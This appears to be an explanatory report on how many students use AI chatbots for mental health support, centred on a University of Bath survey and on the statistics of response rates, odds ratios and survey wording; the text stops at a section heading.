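# Students' use of AI for mental health support

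## Chatbots, student mental health services and the terms used in the research

One in four students who answered a survey at the University of Bath, in the west of England, said they had used generative AI for help with their mental health in the previous six months. Some wanted advice when distressed, some wanted to understand their own mental health, and some used the software as a personal therapist or coach, according to the university's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026), published in November. The 2,020 respondents were 9.1% of those invited.

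Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound on request. Here it nearly always means a chatbot that writes replies. "Mental health support" can cover any help with feelings, distress or a mental health problem, from a talk with a friend to treatment, and researchers differ on what they include.

### How a chatbot writes a reply

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), compares its prediction with the real text, and adjusts its numbers slightly to improve later predictions. After enough rounds, it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Developers then train it further on example answers and on people's ratings of competing replies. This further training makes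 the model helpful and polite, but it also gives many chatbots a tendency to agree with the user.

When a student types a message, the model receives it along with the earlier conversation and some standing instructions from the company. It gives every possible next token a probability, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the reply and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Each pick is partly random, so the same message can produce different replies. The same process produces both true and false sentences about an antidepressant, and the false ones read just as smoothly. The model's only information about the student comes from the conversation, so it cannot detect that a student has not left their room for a week, as a flatmate might, unless the student mentions it.

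Companies often use separate software to scan conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or other immediate danger, and it may show a helpline number when it finds them. Researchers call whatever a chatbot does in these situations its crisis response.

### General-purpose and purpose-built chatbots

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general-purpose chatbots. Their makers built them for any task and did not design them as treatment. A purpose-built chatbot is designed specifically for wellbeing or mental health. *A Study on the Factors Associated with College Students’ Intention to Use* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives Woebot and Wysa as examples. Both offer structured material: explanations of common problems, mood tracking, exercises for managing emotions, and self-help based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment that addresses the links between thoughts, feelings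 and actions. One university has built Wysa into its support system so that staff or emergency services can take over the riskier cases.

Early chatbots were largely scripted. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966) picked out keywords and turned a user's statements back into questions. Woebot, which appeared in 2017, was far more polished, but it still chose among replies that people had written in advance. This made it predictable and rather repetitive, a complaint that Fan and colleagues note in earlier research on users. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a few years most students were using a fluent chatbot for their coursework. The *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, drew on 1,054 full-time students and described AI use among UK undergraduates as "near universal". Students can ask the chatbot they use for coursework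 about a panic attack without a download, referral or appointment. Purpose-built chatbots have also adopted language models. One example is Safespace, the student chatbot in *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*.

Both sorts of chatbot receive little oversight. In November 2025 the researcher Jonathan Cantor, quoted by Brown University School of Public Health (2025), said that there were few standard benchmarks for judging chatbots' mental health advice and that companies disclosed little about their training data. Whether a chatbot is regulated as a medical device depends mostly on what its maker intends it to do. In both the UK and the US, software offered to diagnose or treat depression is generally a medical device and must satisfy the device regulator. An all-purpose assistant or a "wellness" app can usually stay outside those rules, even if people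 use it for the same purpose. A purpose-built chatbot may therefore not have been approved by a regulator. University counsellors normally answer to an employer and a professional body and owe their clients confidentiality, whereas chatbot users rely on a privacy policy and the general law.

### Information, emotional support, coaching and psychotherapy

Suppose a student writes: "I've failed two exams, I'm not sleeping, and I can't face telling my parents."

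An informational reply might explain how resits usually work, that stress commonly disturbs sleep, and when to see a doctor about insomnia. An emotionally supportive reply would set the facts aside at first, acknowledge how lonely it is to keep this secret, and perhaps ask which part feels worst. A coaching reply would identify a goal and some steps towards it, such as emailing the tutor tonight, setting a fixed time to get up, and preparing a first sentence for the phone call home.

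Psychotherapy cannot be delivered in a single reply. A therapist would first assess the student, asking how long they have felt this way, whether it has happened before, and whether they have thoughts of suicide. The two would then agree on what keeps the problem going, such as a belief that one failure makes a person worthless, and work on it over several sessions. The therapist would check whether the work was helping and be responsible for acting if the student were in danger. A chatbot can easily write a sentence that a good therapist might say, but assessment, planning and responsibility are harder to supply, and a general-purpose chatbot offers at most the appearance of them.

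Some recognised help falls between these kinds. *From Single-Session Interventions to Scalable Mental Health Support* (Lambert, 2026) describes two examples. In guided self-help, a person works through materials with some support from a practitioner. English clinical guidelines already recommend it as a first option for adult depression. Single-session interventions are short digital programmes designed to be useful in one sitting, and reviews have found small benefits. Jeffrey Lambert, who also led the Bath survey, suggests that generative AI, like these programmes, might be used before, between or alongside ordinary services.

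Studies often use broader categories than these. The Bath survey's "personal therapist or coach" combines two of them, and Fan and colleagues use one term for everything from self-reflection to preliminary psychological support, but exclude diagnosis and psychotherapy. A student who asked ChatGPT about sleep might therefore count as using AI for mental health support in one survey but not in another.

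### What else a distressed student can turn to

Students turn mostly to other people for mental health support. The student research company Cibyl surveyed 4,637 UK students and recent graduates for its 2026 mental health study. Wonkhe's *Students are turning to chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports that 47% had turned to friends, partners or colleagues, 40% to family, 19% to school or university medical teams, 18% to chatbots and 16% to academic staff. The figure for friends, partners and colleagues was down from 57% in 2021. The fall may partly reflect a change in who answered, since in a single year graduates went from 6% to 20% of Cibyl's sample, and over-25s from about a quarter to nearly half. For counselling, 60% preferred to have it in person and 19% online.

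Mental health need among young adults in the UK has grown, though how much depends on the measure. *Improving Student Mental Health through Higher Education-NHS Partnerships* (2026), from the Higher Education Mental Health Implementation Taskforce, which the UK government set up, cites a national survey in which 25.8% of people aged 16 to 24 had a common mental health condition in 2023/24, up from 17.5% in 2007. *Student mental health in 2025* (2026), from TASO, a British centre for evidence on higher education, puts the share of UK undergraduates reporting a mental health difficulty at 18.9% in 2025, up from 6.1% in 2017. This tripling in eight years is far steeper than the rise in the national survey, and greater willingness to report a difficulty may account for some of it.

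Universities have responded by expanding their support. Dickinson's *The support paradox is a poverty problem* counts 113 signatories to the University Mental Health Charter, a scheme for improving provision, but 17% of Cibyl's respondents knew of no support at their university. The Higher Education Mental Health Implementation Taskforce doubts that the expansion can last. Universities lack the money and clinical expertise for the more severe cases, and in some places they provide care that they have no statutory responsibility to provide. That responsibility belongs to the National Health Service (NHS), which had 3.8 million people in contact with its mental health services in England in 2023/24, 39% more than five years before. The NHS still has long waits and high thresholds for treatment, so some students who are too ill for the campus service don't qualify for NHS care. In a 2024 survey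 by UMHAN, the network of university mental health advisers, members were particularly concerned about waits for autism and ADHD assessments, although only 92 of them responded.

Education Business' *One in 16 university students accessing counselling* reports that the average wait for university counselling in the UK was 2.5 weeks from referral to treatment, with wide variation between universities. The figures, which a think tank obtained through freedom of information requests, are for 2018/19, before the pandemic, and are at best a rough guide to current waits.

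American data are more recent and show a different trend in need. Whitford (2026), in *Student Mental Health Improving, but Slowly*, reports results from the 2025–26 Healthy Minds Study of 67,477 students at 107 colleges and universities. Of these students, 34% had symptoms of depression, down from 37% the year before but well above the 25% in 2015–16. Symptoms of anxiety were present in 30%, down from 32% the year before but well above the 21% in 2015–16. One student in ten reported suicidal thoughts, almost the same share as a year earlier.

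US college students get counselling sooner than this level of need might suggest. *Annual Survey for Reporting Period July 1, 2024 through June 30, 2025*, by Bruns, LeViness and colleagues, draws on answers from 488 counselling centre directors, nearly all in the US, and reports an average wait of 7.9 days for a first therapy appointment. The average was 8 days the year before and 9.2 the year before that, according to AUCCCD (2025), the directors' association. *As Student Needs Rise, Campus Counseling Centers Confront Budget and Provider Shortages*, from TimelyCare, a company that sells online care to colleges, reports similar waits, with about 40% of centre leaders putting the usual wait at under three days and another 33% at three to seven. Lengthening waits are therefore a poor explanation for American students' interest in chatbots.

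Counselling centres run short of time for students once treatment has begun. In the survey by Bruns and colleagues, 80.8% of directors said their centre had difficulty meeting demand, and 57% coped by booking most or all appointments a fortnight apart. The average client in individual therapy attended 5.6 sessions. A quarter of clinical posts changed hands during the year, and fewer than half the centres were fully staffed for all twelve months. Only about 11% of students use these centres in a year. Fan and colleagues list the usual reasons others stay away, including stigma, lack of time, a wish to cope alone and not knowing what is available. According to *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, a chatbot can seem "available, non-judgmental, and easy to approach".

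At night, a helpline is usually the only way left to reach a person. Two-thirds of the American centres pay an outside company for after-hours crisis support, and anyone in the US can call or text 988. In the UK, the Samaritans answer calls around the clock, and many universities have a Nightline, where student volunteers listen to other students. TASO notes that the Nightline Association, which checked the quality of dozens of these services, has closed. The local lines have lost that shared support but have not necessarily closed themselves.

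### Cross-sectional surveys, confidence intervals and odds ratios

Most of the evidence on students and chatbots comes from cross-sectional surveys, in which researchers question each person once. These surveys can show that two things are correlated, but not which came first. If students with poor wellbeing use chatbots more, they may have turned to chatbots because of low mood, the chatbots may have worsened their mood, or something else, such as loneliness, may have caused both.

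Every figure from a sample also carries some chance error. Researchers express this as a confidence interval, which is the range of values compatible with the data, given chance variation in who was sampled. If a quarter of 2,000 respondents say yes, the usual 95% interval runs from about 23% to 27%. This interval doesn't account for the people who never replied. If a university invites 10,000 students, 1,000 answer, and 250 of those use AI for support, the survey's figure is 25%. But if only 10% of the 9,000 who didn't answer use it, the true share is 11.5%, far outside the 95% interval calculated from the replies.

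Low response rates are normal in this field. Around 10% of those invited each year answer the survey behind the figures from TASO. Its analysts adjust for gender, ethnicity and other known differences, and they argue that any remaining skew should stay roughly constant, which makes trends more reliable than the figures for any single year. But they do not treat the latest rise, from 17.9% to 18.9%, as established. If there had been no real change, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% limit.

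To compare groups, researchers often report an odds ratio. Take 100 students with a low wellbeing score (a number from a short questionnaire on how a person has lately felt and functioned) and 100 other students. Suppose 35 of the first hundred use AI for support and 20 of the second. The odds of use are the number of users divided by the number of non-users:

| | Use AI | Do not | Odds of use |
|---|---|---|---|
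| Low wellbeing | 35 | 65 | 35 ÷ 65 ≈ 0.54 |
| Other students | 20 | 80 | 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25 |

Dividing 0.54 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 2.15. But 35% is only 1.75 times 20%, so it would be wrong to report that unhappy students are "more than twice as likely" to use AI. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages when the behaviour is rare (3.5% against 2% gives an odds ratio of 1.78), but the difference grows as the behaviour becomes more common. Researchers still use odds ratios because the standard method of accounting for age, gender and other differences produces them. They call the results "adjusted" odds ratios.

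An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. In the example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 4.1, which just excludes 1 but leaves the size of the difference very uncertain. With ten times as many students and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 1.8 and 2.6.

A survey can show how common something is among the people who answered, and what tends to accompany it. Interviews can show what students do with a chatbot and why, but not how many others do the same. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people by chance to a chatbot or a comparison, so they can attribute a difference in outcome to the chatbot. Sending a chatbot prepared messages shows how it replies to those messages, but not what a student would do after reading the answer. A case report can describe in detail what happened to one person, but it usually cannot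 establish how often such things happen or whether the chatbot was the cause.

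## The University of Bath survey

Jeffrey Lambert, an associate professor in health psychology at Bath, and colleagues published the survey in November 2026 in JMIR Mental Health, a peer-reviewed journal. The survey was cross-sectional and covered one university. Waterman (2026) reports in *One in four students use AI for mental health support* that every student at Bath could take part. That fits the 9.1% response rate, since the 2,020 respondents would be 9.1% of about 22,200 people.

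### What the researchers found

The main result is the share of students who had used AI for mental health support at least once in the previous six months. Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) gives the share as 25.1%, and RexMolón's *IA y salud mental*, an article on a Spanish science news site, gives the number of students as 503. Someone who asked ChatGPT about exam nerves once and someone who talked to it every night both count as users, so the figure measures how many students had tried AI for this purpose but is a poor guide to how much they depended on it.

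A smaller group, 8.6%, had used AI as a personal therapist or coach. RexMolón gives the figure for each use as a percentage of all respondents, and Waterman reads the 8.6% the same way. That is about 173 students, or roughly a third of the 503 users. If the percentage referred to users alone, it would mean 43 students. Allowing for chance error, the share is between about 7% and 10%.

The University of Bath announcement summarises the question on AI use without quoting it, and wording can greatly affect a figure like this. Some students take "mental health support" to mean only help with serious problems. If a question adds examples such as stress or poor sleep, more of them will remember a time they used AI for one. Students may also disagree about what counts as using generative AI. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so a student who looks up the symptoms of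 a panic attack may read one without having chosen to use AI.

Use was highest among students with very low wellbeing, more than a third of whom reported it. How unusual these students are depends on the questionnaire and cut-off score the researchers used. On the WHO-5, for instance, a common questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, researchers often treat 50 or below as poor wellbeing and 28 or below as a sign of likely depression. A "very low" group based on the lower cut-off would be much smaller and more distressed than one based on the higher.

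Students with a declared disability were also more likely than others to report using AI for mental health support. At UK universities, "disability" normally covers long-term mental health conditions, along with autism, ADHD, dyslexia and physical impairments. The disability result may partly repeat the wellbeing result, because some students belong to both groups. An odds ratio for disability adjusted for wellbeing would show how much of the difference remains among students with the same level of wellbeing.

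### Why 503 out of 2,020 is not 25.1%

Dividing 503 by 2,020 gives 24.9%, slightly below the published 25.1%. The most likely reason is that a few people skipped the question, since researchers usually calculate a percentage from the people who answered that item. A total of 2,001 to 2,007 answers would give 25.1%, which would mean that 13 to 19 respondents, less than 1%, left the question blank.

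The percentage may also have been weighted to give more influence to groups that answered less often, in which case it need not match a simple division. Or someone might have made a mistake, since 507 or 508 users out of 2,020 would give 25.1%. Small mismatches like this are common in survey reports. *ChatGPT for mental health support*, a survey of students in British Columbia by Daswani, Koo and colleagues, reports 259 of 392 as 66.6%, although the division gives 66.1%. Three missing answers would explain the difference.

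This makes no important difference at Bath, where both figures round to a quarter. Non-response among students creates much more uncertainty.

### What a 9.1% response rate does to the figure

The confidence interval of about 23% to 27% accounts only for random variation. About 20,180 of the students invited did not take part, and the survey has no data on their use of AI.

If none of the students who did not respond had used AI for mental health support, the 503 users would be the only ones at Bath, or 2% of everyone invited. If all of them had, the share would be 93%. Both extremes are absurd, but the data alone cannot exclude them or anything in between. A survey with the same result and a 60% response rate would put the share between 15% and 55%, which is still a wide range but rules out more.

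The Bath survey's response rate of 9.1% is low but close to that of the survey behind TASO's figures. *Artificial intelligence use patterns, attitudes, and psychological distress among medical students* covered 249 students, only 19.5% of those eligible. A low response rate does not necessarily make a result wrong. The Bath survey's figure of 25% would be about right if AI users and non-users were equally likely to reply, but inaccurate if the two groups replied at different rates.

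Suppose that users were *k* times as likely as non-users to answer. The odds of use among the respondents are then *k* times the odds among all students. If *q* is the share of users in the survey, the true share is:

true share = *q* ÷ (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*))

With *q* at 0.25 and *k* at 2, this is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1.5), or about 14%. If users were half as likely to answer as non-users, it would be 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.375), or 40%. The table shows these and other cases. In every row, 9.1% of all students reply, and a quarter of the respondents are users.

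| Response rate among AI users | Response rate among non-users | True share of users |
|---|---|---|
| 22.8% | 7.6% | 10% |
| 15.9% | 8.0% | 14% |
| 12.5% | 8.3% | 18% |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | 25% |
| 6.8% | 10.2% | 33% |
| 5.7% | 11.4% | 40% |

A low response rate is risky because small absolute differences in response rate between users and non-users can produce these errors. The true share would be 14% if 16% of users and 8% of non-users replied, a gap of eight percentage points. If more than about 57% of all students had replied and a quarter of the respondents were users, users could not have been twice as likely as non-users to reply, because more than 100% of users would have had to respond.

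It is unclear whether 14% or 40% is closer to the truth. People are more willing to answer questionnaires about things that concern them, so a student who has talked to a chatbot about depression has more reason to open a survey on the subject. *ChatGPT for mental health support* reported a figure of about 66%, far above Bath's. Its researchers told students at the start of the questionnaire that they wanted to understand the use of AI for academic purposes and mental health support. Other differences between the surveys may explain much of the gap, but an introduction like this probably attracts users. The attraction would have been weaker at Bath if the invitation described a general survey of student wellbeing.

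Some users may also have stayed away, either because they were embarrassed about confiding in a chatbot or because very low mood made even a short questionnaire seem like too much effort. But a shortage or surplus of unhappy students would not change the overall figure by much. For example, if a fifth of the respondents had very low wellbeing, and 35% of them used AI compared with 22.5% of the others, the overall figure would be 25%. At the same rates of use, the true share of users would be 23.8% if only a tenth of all Bath students had very low wellbeing, and 27.5% if two-fifths did. The true share could be as far away as 14% or 40% only if students' decisions to reply depended on AI use itself, or on something closely tied to it, such as an interest in the technology. Users seem more likely to have replied out of interest in the topic than to have stayed away out of embarrassment.

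The true share is therefore more likely to be somewhat below 25% than above it, and 14% is more plausible than 40%. But 14% would require users to be twice as likely to reply as non-users, which would be a strong effect. If they were one and a half times as likely to reply, the true share would be 18%. Mass General Brigham's *Study finds highly distressed students use AI for mental health* also reports 18% for 675 American college students, using data from a broader mental health survey. This match is weak support, because the American data are from 2024–25 and chatbot use may have changed since.

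The university could correct for some of this by comparing respondents' age, sex and course with its records of everyone invited, then giving more weight to groups that replied less often. If women were 65% of respondents but 50% of students, each woman's answer would count as less than one response and each man's as more than one. But this works only if users and non-users within each group were equally likely to reply. Universities don't record which students use AI for mental health support, so researchers cannot weight for that directly.

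### Comparing groups of students

The comparison between students with very low wellbeing and the rest is more reliable than the overall percentage. Suppose again that users were twice as likely as non-users to reply, whatever their wellbeing. The odds of use in both groups would then be double their true value, so the survey's 35% would correspond to a true 21%, and its 22.5% to a true 13%. But the odds ratio would still be correct, because dividing one group's odds by the other's cancels out the doubling. It would also be correct if unhappy students were more likely to reply, provided that this applied equally to users and non-users.

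The comparison is misleading if students who both have very low wellbeing and use AI for mental health support are especially likely to reply. Suppose 20% of students use AI this way, whether or not their wellbeing is very low. Students reply at a rate of 10%, except that users with very low wellbeing reply at 20% because they find the survey especially relevant. Of 1,000 students with very low wellbeing, 40 of the 200 users and 80 of the 800 non-users reply. A third of these respondents (40 out of 120) are therefore users, compared with a fifth of the other respondents, even though both groups of students use AI at the same rate.

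Such a pattern could have exaggerated the Bath result, but it probably does not fully explain it. Mass General Brigham also reports higher use among students with severe symptoms. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that use was concentrated among more vulnerable pupils in England, although only 2.7% of the whole sample had used AI in this way.

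Even if the difference is real, it doesn't establish whether students' low wellbeing came before or after they used AI. Wellbeing questionnaires usually cover the last week or two, while the question on AI covered six months. One student might have used a chatbot in the first month, felt better, and then had a bad fortnight just before the survey. Another might have felt low throughout and turned to AI in the final week. Both would appear in the results as users with very low wellbeing. More than a third of students with very low wellbeing had used AI, but most presumably had not.

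### From the results to the headlines

The first sentence of the University of Bath announcement accurately refers to one in four students who responded to the survey, but its headline refers only to "one in four students". Times Higher Education's headline also leaves out the university's name, which appears in the line below. As a result, a finding about 503 people at Bath reads like a finding about students in general.

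Coverage of the survey also changed the verbs. The researchers counted students who had used AI at least once in six months, but in headlines students "turn to" AI or "use" it, which suggests a habit. The line under the headline in Times Higher Education describes students with the lowest wellbeing as "more likely to rely on the tools". Some of them may well rely on chatbots, but the 25.1% can also include a student who used one once and found it useless. Waterman's article similarly describes 8.6% of respondents as *viewing* AI as a personal therapist or coach, while the university describes them as using it as one. A student can ask a chatbot to act as a coach for half an hour without believing that it is one.

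Waterman also writes that using chatbots for wellbeing support is becoming increasingly common. That is probably true, but a one-time survey cannot show it. Lambert also goes beyond the data when he says in the announcement that generative AI is "already changing how people seek support for their mental health". To measure change, researchers would have to ask comparable students the same question at least twice. With about 2,000 respondents each time, the share would have to change by nearly three percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and even then the cause could be a difference in who replied.

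The same article suggests that students have turned to AI largely because many of them have mental health difficulties and resources are limited. The wellbeing result is consistent with the first explanation, but the published figures do not test the second because they do not compare students who were waiting for counselling with students who were not. Waterman also mentions American lawsuits that link ChatGPT to suicides, but the Bath researchers did not measure whether AI had harmed anyone.

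The survey also did not measure whether using AI had helped anyone. A student who calmed down after a conversation with ChatGPT and one who came away with bad advice both count as users. The high use among students with very low wellbeing does not show whether chatbots helped them. Showing that would require information on how students' wellbeing changed and how it would have changed without the chatbot.

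### The researchers' cautions and their next study

The researchers note that they surveyed a single university, that 9.1% of those invited took part, and that the results may not represent students across the UK. Lambert sees "enormous potential" for AI to make mental health information and support more accessible and personal, but he separates that potential from what is known about safety and effectiveness. He and his colleagues list inaccurate information, loss of privacy and poor replies to people in crisis as risks. These are reasons for further research, and the survey did not estimate how often any of them occurs.

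They recommend that universities recognise that students already use AI for mental health support and help students understand its safety, privacy and limits. This recommendation depends little on the exact percentage, because even if the true share at Bath were 14%, that would be about 3,100 people. Bath's student support staff have already written guidance for students, *Thinking about using GenAI for wellbeing support*, with help from Lambert's department.

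The team is now expanding the work into a UK-wide study at several universities. It will examine how students use AI for mental health support, the possible benefits and risks, and how student support services should respond. It should also show how much use varies between universities, which the Bath survey could not. Use may differ, for example, between a university with many computing students and one with many trainee nurses, or between universities with long and short waits for counselling.

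A larger sample would not fix non-response, however. With 20,000 respondents and the same 25% result, the interval for chance error would shrink to about 24.4% to 25.6%. But if the response rate were again only 9.1%, the true share could still be anywhere from about 2% to 93%.

A small follow-up of students who did not reply would help far more. Suppose researchers picked 400 of them at random, pursued them with a single question and a small payment, and got answers from 300. If 45 of the 300 were users, the best estimate for the whole student body would drop from 25% to about 16%. The range of possible values would also be much narrower, from about 12% if none of the remaining 100 were users to about 35% if all of them were, give or take a few points for chance.

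## How many students use AI for mental health support

*Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that published estimates of the share of AI users who use it for mental health support range from 3% to 70%. The paper's own estimate, about 27%, covers people of all ages, so we can infer little from it about students in particular, but survey results for students vary for many of the same reasons.

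### How Bodner and colleagues reached 27%

In August 2025, the team searched Google, Google Scholar and the medical research database PubMed for phrases such as "AI therapy", then followed up the references in the results. They searched the general web as well as academic databases because many of the figures come from companies, charities and pollsters. They excluded preprints, surveys conducted before 2024, and surveys about physical health or romantic role-play. They screened 61 of about 27,000 records and kept 13, then added six more after a second search in April 2026.

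The team sorted the surveys' many different terms into therapy, emotional support and wellness support, and counted all three as mental health support. The average share of students using AI for such support was 30% when every survey counted equally and 27% after weighting.

The 3% and the 70% measure different things. The 3% is a share of conversations. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, classified 4.5 million conversations and found that 131,484 of them (2.9%) were "affective", a category that included seeking emotional support. If every user had 100 conversations a year, 97 about coursework and three about panic attacks, only 3% of conversations would be affective, but every user would have had some.

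Bodner and colleagues cite a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers for the 70% figure. But according to their table, 12% of those teenagers had used AI for emotional or mental health support. The 70% is probably the share who had ever tried an AI companion for any purpose. The table also includes a web survey of 506 people in India, in which 88% of students reportedly turned to AI in times of stress.

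The 27% estimate also has weaknesses. Three commercial surveys, by SurveyMonkey, Norton and Kantar, supply about two-thirds of the roughly 68,000 respondents, so they dominate any average weighted by sample size. Bodner and colleagues used the figure for millennials, 23%, to represent SurveyMonkey's 25,030 American adults, although only 8% of baby boomers used AI this way. Norton's 36% is the share of parents who reported that their child used AI for emotional support or companionship. Bodner and colleagues describe the 27% as a percentage of AI users, but several of the surveys give percentages of all respondents, including people who had never used a chatbot. They acknowledge that an exact estimate is impossible without agreed definitions.

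Their average for university students is much lower, at 12.3%, and appears to rest on two surveys. One, *Chatbot-delivered mental health support* (Rackoff, Zhang and Newman, 2025), found that 20 of 428 students at an American university (4.7%) had sought mental health support from a chatbot. The other found that 19.9% of 176 nursing students in northern Jordan had used AI for such support. The 12.3% average is the midpoint of the two results, whereas pooling the students would give 9%. Both surveys are old for this subject, since the American students answered in early 2024 and the Jordanian students in February 2025.

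### The main surveys

The best-sampled figures come from two American surveys of people aged 12 to 21. Both used panels recruited at random from US households, and about half of the young people invited took part, compared with 9.1% at Bath. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) found that 13.1% of those surveyed in February and March 2025 had ever sought advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. The share was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21, but that group had only 147 respondents. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) used a similar question in November 2025 and found 19.2% overall and 24.1% among 322 respondents aged 18 to 21. Many people of that age are not students, so even these figures only approximate use among university students.

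The largest recent British source is the Cibyl Student Mental Health Study 2026, with 4,637 respondents. Wonkhe reports that 33% used an AI tool to help manage their mental health, while 18% named a chatbot as one of the places they had turned to when struggling. The most common use was finding clarity, solutions or a series of steps for a difficult situation (22%), followed by venting worries and frustrations (19%), getting coping strategies and help with stress, anxiety or low mood (11%), and having a responsive conversation partner (10%). Smaller numbers tracked their moods or kept a kind of journal. Wonkhe gives these as percentages of the AI users, which would mean that more than a third of users reported none of the four main uses. They may instead be percentages of all respondents, in which case about two-thirds of users went to AI for clarity or solutions.

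Cibyl's previous study had 6,685 respondents from more than 140 universities (Cibyl, 2025). Full-time students made up 86% of that sample but only 64% of the 2026 sample, while the shares of graduates and over-25s rose sharply. The 33% figure therefore describes a group considerably older than typical undergraduates.

*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest share of users among the surveys in the table below. Of 181 first-year applied psychology students at a Belgian university of applied sciences, 73 (40%) had used a chatbot for mental health support.

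| Survey | Who answered | When | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rackoff and colleagues | 428 students at one US university | February–April 2024 | Sought mental health support from a chatbot in the past 12 months | 5% |
| Mass General Brigham | 675 students at two US institutions | 2024–25 | Used AI for mental health | 18% |
| McBain and colleagues, first survey | 1,058 people aged 12–21, US | February–March 2025 | Ever sought advice or help from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% (22.2% at 18–21) |
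| McBain and colleagues, second survey | 1,009 people aged 12–21, US | November 2025 | Ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% (24.1% at 18–21) |
| HEPI | 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates | December 2025 | Used AI this academic year for friendship, company, advice or loneliness | 15% |
| | | | Used counselling or therapy provided solely by AI this academic year | 8% |
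| Bernaerts and colleagues | 181 first-year psychology students, Belgium | October 2025–March 2026 | Any experience of using a chatbot for mental health support | 40% |
| Cibyl, reported by Wonkhe | 4,637 UK students and recent graduates | 2026 study | Use an AI tool to help manage mental health | 33% |
| | | | Turned to a chatbot when struggling | 18% |
| University of Bath | 2,020 students at one UK university | Published November 2026 | Used generative AI for mental health support in the previous six months | 25.1% |

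### Questions about AI and questions about seeking help

Cibyl's two figures come from the same survey, so differences in country, year or recruitment cannot explain why one is nearly twice the other. At least 15% of respondents must have counted as users under the question about AI but not under the question about where they turned for help.

Survey estimates can depend on how the question is worded. A student who asks ChatGPT for a revision timetable because deadlines are making them anxious can truthfully say that they use AI to help manage their mental health. If asked where they turned when they were struggling, the same student may not mention ChatGPT. They may not count a bad week before exams as struggling, or they may think of friends, family and doctors and forget a few exchanges with a chatbot.

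Figures for English teenagers differ much more. Okechukwu and colleagues found 2.7% among more than 24,000 pupils. A Youth Endowment Fund survey found that 25% of 13- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales had used chatbots for mental health advice and support (NTD, *1 in 4 Teens Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 2025). In a YouGov poll, about 40% of young people in England used AI for advice, support or company (AFP, *English youngsters turn to AI for advice*, 2025). The surveys also differ in age range and sampling, so wording cannot explain all of the gap between 2.7% and 40%, but the gap is too large to plausibly come from differences in behaviour alone between groups of English teenagers.

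### Advice, company and therapy

How a survey describes the support also affects the answers. McBain and colleagues asked about feeling sad, angry or nervous because they wanted 12-year-olds to understand the question. Someone who asks a chatbot how to reply to an infuriating flatmate has sought advice while angry, but might not call it mental health support. Other students might avoid the phrase "mental health" because they associate it with illness.

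In December 2025, 15% of HEPI's respondents had used AI that academic year for friendship, company, advice or tackling loneliness, 8% had used counselling or therapy provided solely by AI, and 4% had used counselling or therapy provided partly by AI. Students could choose several options, so the share who chose at least one could be anywhere from 15%, if everyone who had used either kind of therapy also chose the first option, to 27%, if nobody chose more than one. Bath's 25.1% falls within that range, so HEPI's 8% does not necessarily contradict it.

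The 8% is also close to the 8.6% of Bath respondents who had used AI as a personal therapist or coach. The questions differ in wording and in the period they cover, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but both figures suggest that therapy-like use is much less common than asking for advice.

*AI进入大学生社交圈* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a *China Youth Daily* article on AI in students' social lives, reports a Chinese survey of 1,078 young people, mostly university students. About 23% often chatted with AI and confided in it without reserve. Another 20% shared most of their worries with it, 34% chatted occasionally but kept to shallow topics, and 21% had only simple exchanges with almost no personal content. Just 1.9% never chatted with or confided in AI. Depending on which groups one counts, 23%, 43%, 77% or 98% of these young people talk to AI, but only the first two figures come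 close to what most people would mean by emotional support.

Broader wording does not always give a higher number. Cyber Daily's *Aussie youth increasingly turning to AI for mental health advice* (2026) reports on a 2026 poll of young people in New South Wales. In the poll, 29% used AI as a support strategy to manage their mental health and 27% used it for conversation and personal advice, although the second category sounds broader.

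### Ever, in the past six months, or every month

Surveys that ask whether students have *ever* used AI for support include those who tried it once and never again. Surveys that ask about the past month miss most of these students. The gap between the two figures depends on whether the same students keep coming back. If 5% of students ask a chatbot for support in any given month, the six-month figure could range from 5%, if they are always the same students, to 30%, if they are a completely different 5% each month.

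The available data suggest that there are many occasional users and few regular ones. In the November 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues, 19.2% of young people had ever sought mental health advice from a chatbot, 8.2% did so at least monthly, and 3.2% did so at least weekly. Among those who had ever sought such advice, 42.8% did so at least monthly and about 17% at least weekly.

The Belgian survey shows the same drop. Bernaerts and colleagues found that 73 of 181 students (40%) had talked to a chatbot about their mental health. Of those 73, 50 did so rarely, 16 monthly, seven weekly and none daily. This means about 13% of all the students did so at least monthly and 4% at least weekly. The Belgian figure for any use is twice the American one, but the weekly figures are less than a percentage point apart. With only seven weekly users in the Belgian survey, that similarity could easily be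 chance, but it fits the idea that surveys differ most in how many people they count who have tried AI once or twice.

HEPI asked about an unusually short period. Its survey covered "this academic year" but ran in December, when most students were only about three months into the year. Rackoff and colleagues asked about the past 12 months, so a short period does not explain their low figure.

### All students and AI users

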